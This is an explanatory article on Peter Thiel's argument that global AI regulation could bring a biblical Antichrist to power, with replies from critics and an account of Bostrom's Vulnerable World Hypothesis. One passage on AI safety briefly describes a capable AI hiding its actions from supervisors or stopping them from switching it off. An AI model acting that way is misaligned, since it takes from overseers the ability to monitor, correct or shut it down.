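# The Antichrist Argument Against Global AI Regulation

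## The Antichrist in Christian teaching, and the calls to govern AI worldwide

The American investor Peter Thiel is the chief proponent of the Antichrist argument against global AI regulation. He holds that a tyrant of the kind the Bible foretells would come to power by promising to save the world from AI, nuclear war or climate change, and would rule through a world government. In his view, people who campaign for worldwide limits on AI are helping to bring about that tyranny, whether they mean to or not. Thiel has made this case since 2024 in interviews, essays and closed lectures, and AI researchers, Catholic and evangelical writers, and politicians have replied. The debate draws on a handful of biblical passages about the end of history and on a young field of research and policy concerned with the dangers of AI.

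### The biblical passages

The word "antichrist" appears in only two books of the Bible, the short letters 1 John and 2 John. The Greek prefix *anti* means "in place of" as well as "against", so the word can describe a counterfeit Christ or an enemy of Christ. 1 John reminds its readers that they have heard an antichrist is coming, then says that "many antichrists have come" already (1 John 2:18). The letters apply the word to anyone who denies that Jesus is the Christ or that he came in the flesh, and they do not describe the antichrist as the ruler of an empire.

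Christians drew on other books of the Bible for the idea of a single wicked ruler. In 2 Thessalonians 2, Paul (the letter's traditional author) writes to a congregation in northern Greece that feared the day of the Lord, the final judgment, had already arrived. He tells them that a rebellion must come first, and with it the "man of lawlessness", or "man of sin" in older English Bibles. This man will exalt himself above every god, take his seat in the temple of God and declare himself divine. He will deceive people with false signs and wonders until Jesus destroys him. Paul does not call this man the "antichrist", but later readers did.

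In the same chapter, Paul writes that lawlessness is already at work but is held back for now by a restrainer, or *katechon* in Greek. The lawless one will appear only when the restrainer is out of the way. Paul refers to the restrainer once as a thing and once as a person, and he assumes that his readers know what he means, but nobody since has been sure. Tertullian, a North African theologian writing around the year 200, took it to be the Roman state. Jerome, the translator of the Latin Bible, agreed two centuries later, and watched in alarm as invaders overran Rome's western provinces.

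The dispute over AI relies heavily on a shorter passage. In his first letter to the same congregation, Paul warns that the day of the Lord will come like a thief in the night, and that sudden destruction will fall on people when they are saying "peace and safety" (1 Thessalonians 5:3). The verse mentions no ruler or government and identifies the speakers only as "they". In *Voyages to the End of the World*, published in First Things, Thiel and Sam Wolfe take the phrase as the announcement of the Antichrist. The verse has an obvious appeal for a critic of the AI safety movement because it contains the word "safety".

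The imagery of world rule comes from Daniel and Revelation. In Daniel 7, the prophet dreams of four beasts, which Christian tradition read as four successive empires, the last of them Rome. The fourth beast has ten horns, which an angel explains are ten kings. A "little horn" with human eyes and a boastful mouth then comes up among them and overcomes three of the others. Revelation 13 reworks the vision. A beast with seven heads and ten horns rises out of the sea and receives authority over every people and nation. A second beast, from the land, makes everyone take a mark on the right hand or the forehead, without which nobody can buy or sell. The first beast's number is 666. In Revelation 16:16, demonic spirits gather the kings of the world for battle at a place called Armageddon. Thiel uses that word more broadly, for any catastrophe that could end civilisation.

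Hippolytus, Origen and other early theologians treated the little horn, the man of lawlessness and the Antichrist as one person. By the end of the tenth century, a monk named Adso had compiled a full biography of him. Scholars still dispute whether the New Testament contains an individual Antichrist. Catholic and Orthodox Christians have generally expected a future deceiver.

Christians have also named many candidates for the Antichrist. Nero was an early one, and Thiel and Wolfe point out that the letters of his name in Hebrew add up to 666. In 991 Arnulf, the bishop of Orléans, accused Pope John XV of being the Antichrist, and during the Reformation Martin Luther and John Calvin said the same of the papacy as an institution. Britain's ruling elite identified Napoleon as the Antichrist, according to the Christian website Seen and Unseen. The list in First Things also includes the Holy Roman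 Emperor Frederick II, Peter the Great, Hitler and Franklin D. Roosevelt.

The world outlasted all of these men, but theologians kept the old identifications by treating the men as "types", forerunners who show some features of the final figure without being him. Adso put Nero and Domitian, another persecuting emperor, in this class, and Thiel took up the idea when he discussed Nero and Napoleon in an interview at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. In his usage the Antichrist may be a person, a type or a whole system of government, which makes his claim less definite than a prediction about one man. In an older, more cautious tradition, the fourth-century preacher John Chrysostom advised Christians to learn Paul's description and otherwise leave the question alone.

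### Peter Thiel

Thiel was born in Frankfurt and moved to the United States with his family when he was one. He studied philosophy and then law at Stanford, where he met René Girard, a French literary scholar whose writing on rivalry, violence and Christianity influenced him deeply. In 1998 he co-founded the company that became PayPal, the online payments business, and he ran it until eBay bought it in 2002 for $1.5 billion. The next year he started Palantir, which he still chairs. Its software lets armies, intelligence agencies, police forces and companies search and connect their data. In August 2004 he became Facebook's first outside investor, paying $500,000 for about a tenth of the company. By October 2026 his fortune was close to $38 billion.

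Thiel has also backed politicians. Joe Lonsdale, an investor who has been his friend for almost twenty-five years, credits him in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* with the first cheque from Silicon Valley to Donald Trump. Peter Robinson, who interviewed Thiel for the Hoover Institution, said Thiel helped launch the career of JD Vance, now the vice president. The *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat thought there was a good case for calling Thiel the most influential right-wing intellectual of the past twenty years, in an introduction preserved in RealClearReligion's *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist* (2025). A lecture series on the Antichrist by someone less influential would probably have drawn little attention.

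Thiel is open about his religion but not very exact. He began his San Francisco lectures by calling himself "a small-o orthodox Christian" and a "humble classical liberal", according to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025). The small "o" signals assent to traditional Christian belief rather than membership of an Eastern Orthodox church. He told the economist Tyler Cowen in Conversations with Tyler's *Political Theology* that he grew up Lutheran, and he describes himself as a Protestant in First Things' *The Pope and the Antichrist*. He holds no church office, and no denomination has adopted his reading of the Antichrist as its teaching.

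Thiel has money at stake. Tuddenham (2026), in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*, reports his critics' complaint that his Antichrist looks much like the people who want to regulate his businesses. That interest does not refute his argument, but it is a fair reason to examine it closely.

### What AI safety advocates fear, and what they propose

AI safety advocates are researchers and campaigners who want governments or companies to slow, test or limit advanced AI because they think it could cause a catastrophe. Engineers build a modern AI by training a very large mathematical model on text, images and practice tasks, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it performs well, rather than by writing out its behaviour rule by rule. Advocates worry partly because nobody can yet read those numbers and say with confidence what the finished system will do in a new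 situation. The alignment problem is the challenge of getting a system to pursue what its makers intend, and to keep doing so when nobody is watching.

When AI only answered questions, people could ignore a badly aligned system's bad answers. Systems that work on their own for hours or days, write software and operate other people's accounts can do more harm. A system more capable than its supervisors might hide what it was doing or find ways to stop them from switching it off. Advocates call this loss of control, and the most pessimistic expect it to end in human extinction.

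AI could also be dangerous even when it does what people tell it to. A terrorist could use it to help design a pathogen or break into a power grid. Armed forces could hand decisions to weapons that act too fast for any officer to intervene. The advocates also fear that a government or company with far better AI than its rivals could use it to entrench itself permanently, which is close to what Thiel fears.

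The gravest of these outcomes are existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The idea predates today's chatbots and covers more than AI. In a 2003 book, the British astronomer Martin Rees put the odds of surviving the century at "no better than fifty-fifty", with engineered or accidentally released germs among his chief concerns. Robinson read the passage to Thiel in the Hoover Institution interview, and Thiel took it seriously. He listed nuclear war, bioweapons, AI-guided weapons and environmental damage as existential risks, then added a totalitarian world government, the risk that underlies his case against AI regulation.

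Much of the early money and many of the early recruits for AI safety came from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and arithmetic to work out how to do the most good with their time and income. Some of them concluded that preventing extinction mattered more than almost anything else. Thiel attacks the movement by name. Reason reported that in San Francisco he also singled out the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, both widely read among AI safety advocates.

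The proposed remedies differ considerably in how coercive they are and how far they reach. Some call only for action by the companies. A developer can test a model for dangerous abilities before release, let outsiders test it too, and promise to hold it back if it fails. It can also choose to slow down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, urged the whole industry to slow down deliberately so that safety work could catch up. Tuddenham reported that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk publicly backed the call.

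These promises are not binding, so many advocates want national law. A legislature can require testing, make companies report accidents, hold them liable for harm, or require a licence to train the largest models. In the United States, states also pass AI laws, which has led to a separate dispute over preemption, a federal rule that stops states from making or enforcing their own. A person can take either side in that dispute without holding any view about world government.

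A country that restrains its own AI developers through national law may hand the lead to one that does not, and a dangerous system could do damage far from where its developers built it. These concerns have led to interest in international AI governance, which means treaties, inspections, shared standards or permanent bodies that bind more than one country's AI development. Supporters often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit civilian nuclear sites in countries that the agency does not govern. The most demanding plans would have the major powers agree to stop building systems beyond a certain level of ability, and check on one another by tracking the specialised chips that training requires.

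Thiel uses "one-world state" to mean a single government with no rival and no place outside its reach. A testing standard is far from that. An enforced worldwide halt is closer, though the two camps disagree about how much closer.

Not everyone who wants to regulate AI belongs to the AI safety movement. Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, released in May 2026, addressed safeguarding the human person in an age of AI. Barack Obama has pressed Democrats to prepare a plan for AI and has told the party's 2028 presidential hopefuls to put it at the centre of their agendas. Thiel has since targeted both men in his lectures, Tuddenham reported, so his criticism now extends well beyond the researchers who fear extinction.

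### Where Thiel has made the argument

Thiel's views are easier to check in the interviews and the two essays than in the lectures, which he gave to closed audiences. The public knows the lectures through leaked recordings and the accounts of reporters, who chose what to quote. He has also spoken privately at the University of Austin, according to Lonsdale, so a list of his known appearances is probably incomplete.

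- 8 October 2024: Thiel records a two-part interview with Peter Robinson for the Hoover Institution's programme *Uncommon Knowledge*.
- 26 June 2025: The *New York Times* publishes his conversation with Ross Douthat. The date comes from a blog post, New Savanna's *Ross Douthat interviews Peter Thiel, who is clueless* (2025).
- September to October 2025: He gives four off-the-record lectures in San Francisco for ACTS 17 Collective, a Christian nonprofit. The venue was the Commonwealth Club, according to Fortune's *Peter Thiel is delivering 4 private sold-out lectures at a club* (2025). The last three fell on 22 September, 29 September and 6 October by the schedule in The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel, Jeffrey Epstein, and the Antichrist*.
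- November 2025: "Voyages to the End of the World", his first essay with Sam Wolfe, appears in the American religious journal *First Things*; the date is that of the issue, First Things' *Number 357* (2025).
- January 2026: He speaks behind closed doors in Paris, a talk covered by Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel warns the Antichrist and apocalypse are linked*.
- 16 to 18 March 2026: He lectures in Rome. Bove (2026), in *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome*, reported on the visit as it began, and the full dates come from Faggioli (2026), in *Peter Thiel’s antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race*.
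- August/September 2026: His second essay with Wolfe, "The Pope and the Antichrist", appears in First Things' *Aug/Sept 2026* (2026) issue, number 365. It had come out on 15 July, according to Faggioli.
- 28 September to 19 October 2026: He lectures in Nashville on four consecutive Mondays, for some six hours in all, at the Grand Lodge of Tennessee, as reported by Motycka, in *Thiel’s 'Antichrist' Never Turns Up*. Tuddenham covered the talks of 28 September and 5 October, and VisuNews (2026), in *Peter Thiel is a ROME Guy, No Surprise*, those of 12 and 19 October.

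## Thiel's argument: fear of catastrophe brings a world dictator to power

Thiel's argument starts from two old works of fiction about a future Antichrist who rules the world. He thinks neither explains how the Antichrist takes power, and that the twentieth century supplied the explanation. He gave Tyler Cowen a short version of the argument on Conversations with Tyler in February 2024, and gave the fullest version that October in the second half of his Hoover Institution interview with Peter Robinson.

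### Two stories with the same gap

Vladimir Solovyov, a Russian philosopher, published his short tale of the Antichrist in 1900. In it, the states of Europe have freed themselves from half a century of Asian rule and formed a union. A brilliant man of thirty-three, a philanthropist and vegetarian, writes a book that promises universal peace and prosperity, and readers of every party love it. The union makes him president and then emperor, and the rest of the world soon submits. He ends war and hunger. He believes in God, but "in the depths of his soul, he preferred himself", a line Robinson read to Thiel.

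The emperor then calls the Christian churches to a council and offers each something it has long wanted. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) recounts the ending. Most delegates take the offer. An Orthodox elder named John asks the emperor what he personally believes about Christ, and the emperor cannot answer. The Catholic, Orthodox and Protestant leaders who have refused him unite, his empire collapses, and Christ returns.

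Robert Hugh Benson, an English Catholic priest, published the novel *Lord of the World* in 1907. In it, twenty-first-century England has a socialist government and a cult of humanity, and only a dwindling number of Catholics resist. Julian Felsenburgh, an unknown American senator, prevents a war between East and West and becomes President of Europe, then of the world. His air fleet destroys Rome, his government outlaws belief in God, and he hunts the last pope to Nazareth, where the world ends.

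Thiel admires both books and prefers Solovyov's, but he objects that people in them submit to the Antichrist for no good reason. As he puts it, the Antichrist gives hypnotic speeches that nobody can remember afterwards and swindles listeners out of their souls. Thiel overstates the problem a little, because Benson's Felsenburgh wins the world's gratitude by preventing a war that Europeans dread, so fear partly explains why people submit in that novel. But neither writer could give his villain a weapon that threatened everyone on earth.

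### The argument in seven steps

1. A world dictator would need people to want him, or at least to put up with him. The Bible describes one man taking over the whole world, and he has a single lifetime in which to do it. Nobody would choose a global surveillance state for its own sake, and hypnotic speeches are not a serious explanation.

2. After 1945 there was a better one. In Hoover Institution's *Apocalypse Now*, the first half of the 2024 interview, Thiel mentions a liberal theologian of about 1780 who recommended apocalyptic literature partly as entertainment. Few educated people then believed that anyone could destroy the world. Nuclear weapons changed that, and engineered germs and AI have since added to the dangers. A politician can now offer safety from the end of everything, which is worth far more obedience than safety was worth in 1750. Thiel therefore expects the Antichrist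 to take power by talking about Armageddon all the time and then offering to prevent it.

3. The public has already heard the offer. "One World or None", a propaganda film of 1946, presented world control of atomic energy as the only alternative to destruction. Thiel thinks this is the same choice as "Antichrist or Armageddon?" in secular language. The wording matters to him because people who hear "one world or none" believe they have exactly two options, and since nobody wants no world, they pick one world. The religious version makes both options sound terrible, so people look for another.

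4. Preventing catastrophe by force would take extraordinary powers. Thiel points to Nick Bostrom, who wrote that dangerous technologies call for "effective global governance". To stop anyone anywhere from programming a forbidden AI, Thiel says, the authorities would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". They would also have a motive to discourage unusual opinions, because a scientist with unusual opinions might invent something.

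5. Nobody could restrain such a state or escape from it. Thiel invokes Lord Acton's saying that absolute power corrupts absolutely, and adds that a government of all humanity would be the largest crowd in history, with a crowd's capacity for madness. People who dislike California's taxes can move to Texas. In a world state they would have nowhere to go, and he compares it to East Germany. He also thinks the change would be irreversible.

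6. A world that gave up new technology would drift towards tyranny as well. Without growth, one group can gain only at the expense of another. Thiel expects politics under those conditions to become nasty and then authoritarian, so he does not accept a general halt to dangerous research as the cautious choice.

7. People should therefore look for a third way between catastrophe and world government. Thiel says that they can find one, because he does not believe the future is fixed. He would keep international trade but have sceptics negotiate the treaties, since a negotiator who believes in free trade will not bother with the details. On dangerous technologies, he says that it is even more dangerous not to develop them.

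Thiel can make this case while accepting that AI is dangerous. In 2024 he said he believed the effective altruists were winning Silicon Valley's debate about AI, because the technology has many dangerous corner cases. He was harsher in Nashville in autumn 2026, where he said the movement's ideology "has brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI", Tuddenham reported.

The seventh step is much vaguer than the rest. Thiel's rule for trade also seems to allow an AI treaty if hard-headed sceptics write it, but he does not discuss that possibility in the interview.

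### The stagnation premise

The sixth step rests on a view Thiel held long before he began lecturing on the Antichrist. He believes that scientific and technical progress has slowed since about the late 1960s, except in what he calls a narrow cone around computers, the internet and perhaps AI. People once expected space planes to replace supersonic ones. He says millennials are not dramatically better off than their parents. He partly blames overspecialised universities, because only specialists in a field can judge whether it is progressing, and they have every reason to say it is.

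He also blames fear. In a San Francisco lecture quoted at length in Michaelson's *Peter Thiel's Surprisingly Simple Antichrist*, Thiel called stagnation and existential risk "complementary, not contradictory". In his view, people who fear catastrophe stop building things, and they don't notice that they have stopped while they argue about it.

*EA as Antichrist*, a summary of Thiel's views on an online forum for effective altruists, includes among his premises that AI is the only promising technology for avoiding stagnation. This premise explains why he cares so much about AI in particular. If it is right, a worldwide halt to AI would remove the last way to avoid stagnation, and step six would follow almost at once.

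Many economists agree with Thiel that growth has slowed. Robert Gordon, in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), found that American productivity grew much more slowly after 1970 than in the preceding half-century. But he argues that it slowed because electricity, running water and the car could transform daily life only once. If he is right, frightened regulators did not cause most of the slowdown, and removing them would not end it. Slow growth also may not lead to tyranny. The Depression helped to bring Hitler to power, but Japan has grown very slowly since the early 1990s and is still a democracy.

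### From mad scientist to Luddite

Thiel opened the San Francisco series on 15 September 2025 by claiming that in the seventeenth or eighteenth century the Antichrist would have been "a Dr. Strangelove", an evil scientist like the one in Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film. He described the modern version as "a Luddite" opposed to all scientific work, according to the recordings quoted in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer*. The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s.

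Thiel and Sam Wolfe explain the change in "Voyages to the End of the World", their first essay for First Things. They read a comic, a manga and two classics as a four-century debate about whether science will summon the Antichrist or hold him off.

Thiel and Wolfe begin with Francis Bacon, the English statesman and philosopher who promoted experimental science. In his unfinished story *New Atlantis* (1626), sailors blown off course reach the island of Bensalem, where a secretive research college has medicines, submarines and flying machines that Europe lacks. The college sends spies abroad to collect discoveries, and its members decide which of their own inventions to reveal. Thiel and Wolfe conclude that Joabin, a courteous islander who befriends the narrator, secretly rules the island and is the Antichrist. One of their clues is the island's name, which they translate as "son of peace"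 or "son of safety". They suppose that Bensalem would have conquered the world in the missing ending. Bacon states none of this, and Thiel and Wolfe suspect that he was an atheist playing with the idea. Joabin is still their early Antichrist, a man who rules because his scientists can do things nobody else can.

Jonathan Swift, an Anglican clergyman, replied a century later with *Gulliver's Travels*. The king of his flying island, Laputa, punishes unpaid taxes by blocking the sun over the people below. The astronomers on board live in constant fear that a comet will destroy the earth. In the academy at Lagado, a professor tries to extract sunbeams from cucumbers. Swift thought the new science was partly fraud and partly a tool for tyrants. Thiel and Wolfe accept the second point but say that Bacon won the argument, since Edison's light bulb, vaccines and steamships all became real, as did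 the machine gun and dynamite. They call Los Alamos, where American scientists built the atomic bomb, the end of Baconian science. The bomb was the most powerful thing science had ever made, and afterwards people were too frightened to want more.

Thiel's argument uses Adrian Veidt, the villain of Alan Moore's comic *Watchmen* (1986–87), as an example. Veidt, a pacifist billionaire who admires Alexander the Great, wants to prevent a nuclear war. He builds a giant fake alien and drops it on New York, killing millions. Terrified by what they believe is an attack on the planet, the Americans and Soviets form a world government, which gives Veidt the peace he wanted.

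Moore's story ends at about the moment when the bargain looks best. Thiel and Wolfe prefer *One Piece*, the Japanese pirate manga that Eiichiro Oda began in the 1990s, because it takes place eight hundred years into the rule of a World Government. A hidden monarch named Imu heads the regime, which forbids the study of an earlier age, suppresses that age's technology, and orders the execution of a scientist who tells the public about it. The manga has sold more than 570 million copies, so many people know the example.

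These stories are not evidence that fear leads to world government, since their writers chose what happens. The word "Luddite" also does not quite fit Veidt or Imu, because Veidt builds his alien in a laboratory and Imu has a weapon like a nuclear bomb. Both keep advanced technology for themselves and deny it to others, much as Bacon's college withholds its inventions. A state that watched every keystroke would have to do the same. A ruler who hoards technology is a more plausible danger than one who wants to "stop all science", because a ruler who succeeded in stopping it would soon lose the means to police anyone.

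Thiel discussed this point in his *New York Times* interview with Ross Douthat. He said that an evil genius with a machine was no longer a convincing Antichrist and that someone like the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg was far more likely. Lonsdale quotes a remark from the same interview that one-world governance has become the default solution to existential risks. Douthat then asked whether an Antichrist might use Palantir's surveillance technology, an exchange that *Reason* also describes. Thiel said he did not think that was what he was doing, but he did not explain in detail what would prevent such use.

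### What Thiel told the San Francisco audience

The organisers sold the four lectures only as a set, according to their listing, Luma's *The Antichrist*. The lectures would draw on René Girard, Bacon, Swift, the cardinal and theologian John Henry Newman, and Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who joined the Nazi party, according to the same listing. Recordings reached several newsrooms within days of the last lecture. The whole series lasted eight hours, according to Dastin (2025), *Peter Thiel in talk on ‘Antichrist’ says he told Elon Musk*.

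In the most quoted passage, from the second lecture, Thiel spoke of "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who "argue for world government to stop science", and named Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Greta Thunberg. In the first lecture he had used Thunberg and Yudkowsky as examples of the Luddite type.

Some reports got the list wrong. Michaelson includes Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who opposes most AI regulation, but the passages he quotes do not mention Andreessen. The *Guardian*'s longer excerpts suggest how the mistake arose. Thiel brought Andreessen up as a joke, saying he could not be the Antichrist because the Antichrist is popular. In the same excerpts he says that listeners should not take Thunberg for the Antichrist herself and that she is at most a type or shadow of one. He also said he would listen to anyone who made a serious case that Donald Trump was the Antichrist.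 A spokesman later explained that Thiel does not believe it and was challenging Trump's critics to try, according to The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.‘*

The word "legionnaires" criticizes the consequences of these people's work more than their motives. Lichtenberg reads Thiel as regarding them as naive recruits who are helping to build institutions that someone worse will take over. None of the three is campaigning against science as a whole. Thunberg regularly tells politicians to listen to scientists. Yudkowsky wants governments to end the race to superintelligence by treaty, which would stop one line of research. Thiel was once closer to Yudkowsky than the lectures suggest. Gizmodo, citing a book about OpenAI, reported that Thiel began funding Yudkowsky's institute in 2005 and that the two helped start a conference on the future of AI the following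 year.

Thiel spent much of his time on how one man could conquer the world quickly enough, a question that has little to do with AI. He noted that Christ and Alexander the Great both died at about 33 and guessed that the Antichrist would be young. He thought money was the fastest route to power and cited Bill Gates, who was a billionaire at 31, though he dismissed the idea that Gates was the Antichrist.

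This led him, in the third lecture, to tax. He said that since 2000 governments had built an "incredible machinery of tax treaties, financial surveillance, and sanctions architecture", and Reason reports that he treated it as part of an "Antichrist-like system". He listed the parts:

- the Patriot Act, which widened American surveillance after the attacks of September 2001;
- the erosion of Swiss banking secrecy;
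- the Common Reporting Standard, under which countries tell one another about foreigners' accounts;
- FinCEN, the US Treasury office that polices money laundering;
- SWIFT, the messaging network through which banks arrange international payments.

Thiel complained that "it's become quite difficult to hide one's money" and linked this to the mark of the beast in Revelation. AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025) quotes him as saying the system leaves rich people with an "illusion of power and autonomy".

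Thiel's examples show that a government can now cut a person or a whole country off from much of the world's banking, which was far harder in 1950. They are weaker evidence of a world government, because separate states wrote these rules for their own purposes and the United States, as Thiel acknowledged, has stayed out of the Common Reporting Standard. That is a very large gap, and his one-world state is supposed to have none. The difficulty of hiding money is also a strange complaint to put at the centre of a warning about human freedom, since most people have no fortune to hide.

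Thiel described himself and his friends as part of the resistance. He said he had built PayPal to get around the policies of the world's powers, that governments had partly co-opted it, and that people then needed the digital currencies Bitcoin and Tether. Dastin reports that Thiel thinks great fortunes could help counter an Antichrist unless they are first seized through taxes and sanctions. Thiel said he had urged Elon Musk to abandon a public pledge to give away most of his wealth, arguing that the money would go to left-wing nonprofits chosen by Gates.

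He offered everyone else less guidance. Reason reports that he refused to give a "systematic formula" for fighting the Antichrist and told the audience to think for themselves. This fits his belief in free will, and a lecturer can leave questions open, but it makes the argument hard to apply. A listener who accepted the whole argument would still not know whether Thiel would object to a treaty requiring countries to report AI accidents, or only to a global police force.

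### Whether nobody worries about the Antichrist

Thiel separately argues that world government deserves more attention than it gets. He told Robinson that newspapers discuss Armageddon every day and nobody minds, but a person who brings up the Antichrist hears "what planet are you from?" Thiel infers that people play down the danger of a world state because they are counting on one to save them from other existential risks. He says people should worry about both Armageddon and the Antichrist, but "way more" about the Antichrist, because no one is worried about him. He adds that in the Bible the Antichrist comes before Armageddon.

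The factual claim is wrong about a large part of the United States. The *Left Behind* novels by Tim LaHaye and Jerry Jenkins began to appear in 1995 and have sold more than 60 million copies. Their Antichrist, Nicolae Carpathia, becomes secretary-general of the United Nations when millions of people suddenly vanish and the world panics. He persuades the nations to disarm and turns the UN into a single world government. This is very nearly Thiel's scenario, including the cause he found missing in Solovyov and Benson. The essay from USC Dornsife discusses the novels alongside decades of sermons and *A Thief in the Night*, a 1972 film that many evangelicals watched as children.

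Thiel's claim is fairer if he means the people who run laboratories, universities and foreign ministries, few of whom have read *Left Behind*, but it is still too strong. Bostrom, one of Thiel's three legionnaires, co-edited the academic collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008, seventeen years before the lectures. In it, the economist Bryan Caplan wrote about the danger of a lasting world totalitarian state, which is also Thiel's worry, and warned that world government would make it more likely.

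Even a real taboo would prove little about the size of a danger, because people avoid subjects they think aren't worth discussing as well as subjects that frighten them. Effective altruists ask how neglected a problem is when they decide where to put their money, since the first researcher on a subject usually finds out more than the thousandth. But they ask separately how serious the problem is, whereas Thiel treats neglect as an answer to both questions. His suspicion of motive is the better part of his argument, because someone who wants a global authority to stop dangerous AI does have a reason not to dwell on what else that authority might do. Critics are right to press the point.

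### Whether fear leads to a world state

Thiel's second step has had one large test, in the 1940s. In 1943 Wendell Willkie, a former Republican candidate for president, published *One World*, a plea for world government that became an enormous bestseller. After Hiroshima, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, agreed with those who said there could be no permanent peace without world government. Conditions for creating one have seldom been better than they were then, because the new weapon was terrifying, famous scientists were calling for a single authority, and the United Nations had just begun its work.

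No world state followed. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on international control of atomic energy, and each built a huge arsenal. Thiel and Wolfe say that the Cold War "threw a curtain" over the one-world project and that President Kennedy revived it in 1963 with a speech about lasting peace and the abolition of arms. The speech's main practical result was a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but both governments kept their bombs and went on testing underground.

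People who fear a weapon usually fear the country that has it, and want their own side to have it too. The essay comes close to this point when it quotes Schmitt's doubt that humanity can unite politically, since it has no enemy, "at least not on this planet". Veidt has to invent an alien for the same reason. Thiel also told Robinson that anti-communism had opposed a communist world state during the Cold War. By his own account, great-power rivalry can stop frightened people from uniting, so anyone who predicts that fear will bring a world dictator to power has to explain what happens to the rivals.

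Thiel's argument is stronger when applied to existing governments. *Reason* compares his lectures to *Crisis and Leviathan*, a 1987 book in which the historian Robert Higgs argued that the American government grew in each national emergency and never shrank all the way back. The Patriot Act is a good recent example. In 2020, citizens frightened by Covid accepted restrictions they would have found unthinkable a year earlier, but from their own governments rather than a global authority. Those governments closed their borders and outbid one another for masks.

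Thiel could reply in two ways. First, a permanent world state would have to arise only once, so eighty years without one offer limited reassurance. AI safety advocates reason the same way about extinction, and a reader who accepts the reasoning in one case should accept it in the other. Second, AI might unite rival governments as an alien invasion would. Unlike an atomic bomb, which belongs to somebody, an AI that had escaped human control would threaten Washington and Beijing alike, and the two governments might then cooperate in ways they never managed over the bomb. But they are currently competing to build AI. Thiel himself described an AI arms race between the United States and China in the 2024 interview, and in an arms race a frightened government has a reason to build faster.

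## What AI safety advocates ask for, and their answer to Thiel

Thiel names two writers on AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, as legionnaires of the Antichrist. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, is campaigning for an enforced worldwide ban on building AI smarter than people. Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who worked at Oxford until 2024, wrote a paper about what governments might have to do if someone invented a technology that could wreck civilisation. The paper describes something much closer to the surveillance state that Thiel fears, but Bostrom isn't campaigning for it.

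### Bostrom's urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot un-invent a technology, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided drawing a black ball through luck rather than care.

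His main example is an atomic bomb that anyone could make. A real one needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to produce. Suppose instead that Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass were enough to make one. Even if he had kept quiet, other physicists would soon have made the same discovery. Governments might have closed physics departments and confiscated window panes, but they would still have lost cities to extortionists, nihilists and people who wanted to see what would happen.

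The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He uses this term for the present world order, which he describes by three features. Police cannot watch people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from committing a crime that nearly everyone condemns. States have no reliable way to cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. Human motives vary so much that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks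 nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false.

Bostrom sorts the possible black balls by how they would do their damage:

- **Type-1, "easy nukes".** Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual is enough to bring it about.
- **Type-2a, "safe first strike".** A few powerful actors, usually states, gain a strong incentive to use a devastating weapon. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which whoever attacked first would have survived.
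- **Type-2b, "worse global warming".** A great many people each profit from doing slight damage, and the damage adds up to a catastrophe.
- **Type-0, "surprising strangelets".** A technology carries a hidden risk, and responsible people go ahead because they have misjudged it. A physics experiment might unexpectedly convert the planet into an exotic form of matter.

In the paper, Bostrom discusses AI mainly under Type-2a. He describes a race to build superintelligence in which the leading developer must either launch its system before it is safe or give up its lead to someone more reckless.

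He then considers four remedies. The first is to restrict technological development. He rejects a general halt as unrealistic and says it would itself amount to an existential catastrophe, but he favours slowing the most dangerous lines of research while speeding up protective ones. The second is to change people's motives, and he expects little from it. Halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because some weapons would need only one willing user. The other two are extremely effective policing, to stop individuals, and effective global governance, to restrain states, and some black balls would require both.

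Bostrom illustrates how far the policing might go with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The tag has cameras and microphones, and AI interprets the recordings in real time. If the wearer does something suspicious, the feed goes to a "freedom officer" in a "patriot monitoring station", who can ask for an explanation or send a drone or the police. Bostrom calculates that the scheme would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For the population of 2019, the total would be roughly $1.1 trillion a year. He takes the economics seriously, though the names sound satirical, and suggests that the system might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

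### What Bostrom recommends

Bostrom argues that if the urn contains a black ball and people keep inventing, only much stronger policing and global governance would give general protection. This gives people a pro tanto reason to want both, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. Bostrom says he has not settled whether they would be desirable overall, and he does not recommend building the Panopticon. He also warns that despots could use the surveillance to prevent rebellion, and that if a bad ideology captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress". Thiel objects to a one-world state on very similar grounds.

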